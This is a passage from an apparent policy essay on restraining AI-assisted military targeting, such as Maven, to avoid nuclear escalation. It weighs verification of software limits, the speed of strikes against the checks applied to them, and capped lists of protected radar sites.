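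A common objection is that nobody can verify software limits from outside. A could show B's inspectors a program that spares every warning radar, then install a different one. This is a serious problem for any treaty that limits what software may do, but it matters less for expiry dates, source labels and restricted-target lists, because A benefits from not bombing C's tracking station whether or not anyone can inspect its software.

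Verification matters most when a safeguard works by reassuring B. In those cases, rules about visible behaviour are better than promises about code, and B can check a pause or an untouched group of radars more easily than either. Kimball would also require nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. Those audits might reveal careless practice but probably not deliberate deception by a government.

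Another objection is that restraint slows a force, which may then lose more of its own people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the United States could strike in a day, and commanders will not readily give that up. But if stricter checks had removed 2 per cent of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces hit by 6 April, they would have removed 260 targets, less than an average day's strikes. Steven Feldstein, the former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

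Speed matters more for some targets than for others. A launcher that is about to fire may kill people while an analyst looks for a second source. But there is usually time to spend a day checking whether a building that has stood for years is a school or a barracks, even if planners want to hit everything on the first night. Forces could apply the strictest checks to fixed targets and lighter ones to immediate threats. They would then need to monitor how often staff marked a target as urgent just to avoid the stricter checks.

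An enemy that knows which sites are protected can also hide military assets there. During the Vietnam War, the United States restricted bombing around Hanoi, around Haiphong and near the Chinese border, and North Vietnam used those areas to shelter supplies and defences. Keeping the list secret helps, but B could still work out some of it by noticing which sites A never attacks. If the two sides exchanged lists, B could also be tempted to protect ordinary radars by claiming they had a nuclear role.

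Capping the number of protected sites would limit the harm if the list were wrong or abused. Suppose B has 60 coastal radars and A agrees to spare any six that B names. B could name the wrong six or park missile batteries beside them, but A could still attack the other 54. B also would not have to reveal which of the six were truly important. The cap would not stop B from firing at A's aircraft from beside a protected radar. Under the law of war, hospitals misused in this way can lose their protection after a warning. Applying that rule to the radar could cause the escalation the list was meant to prevent, so A would have to try to hit the batteries without damaging the radar, or put up with the fire.
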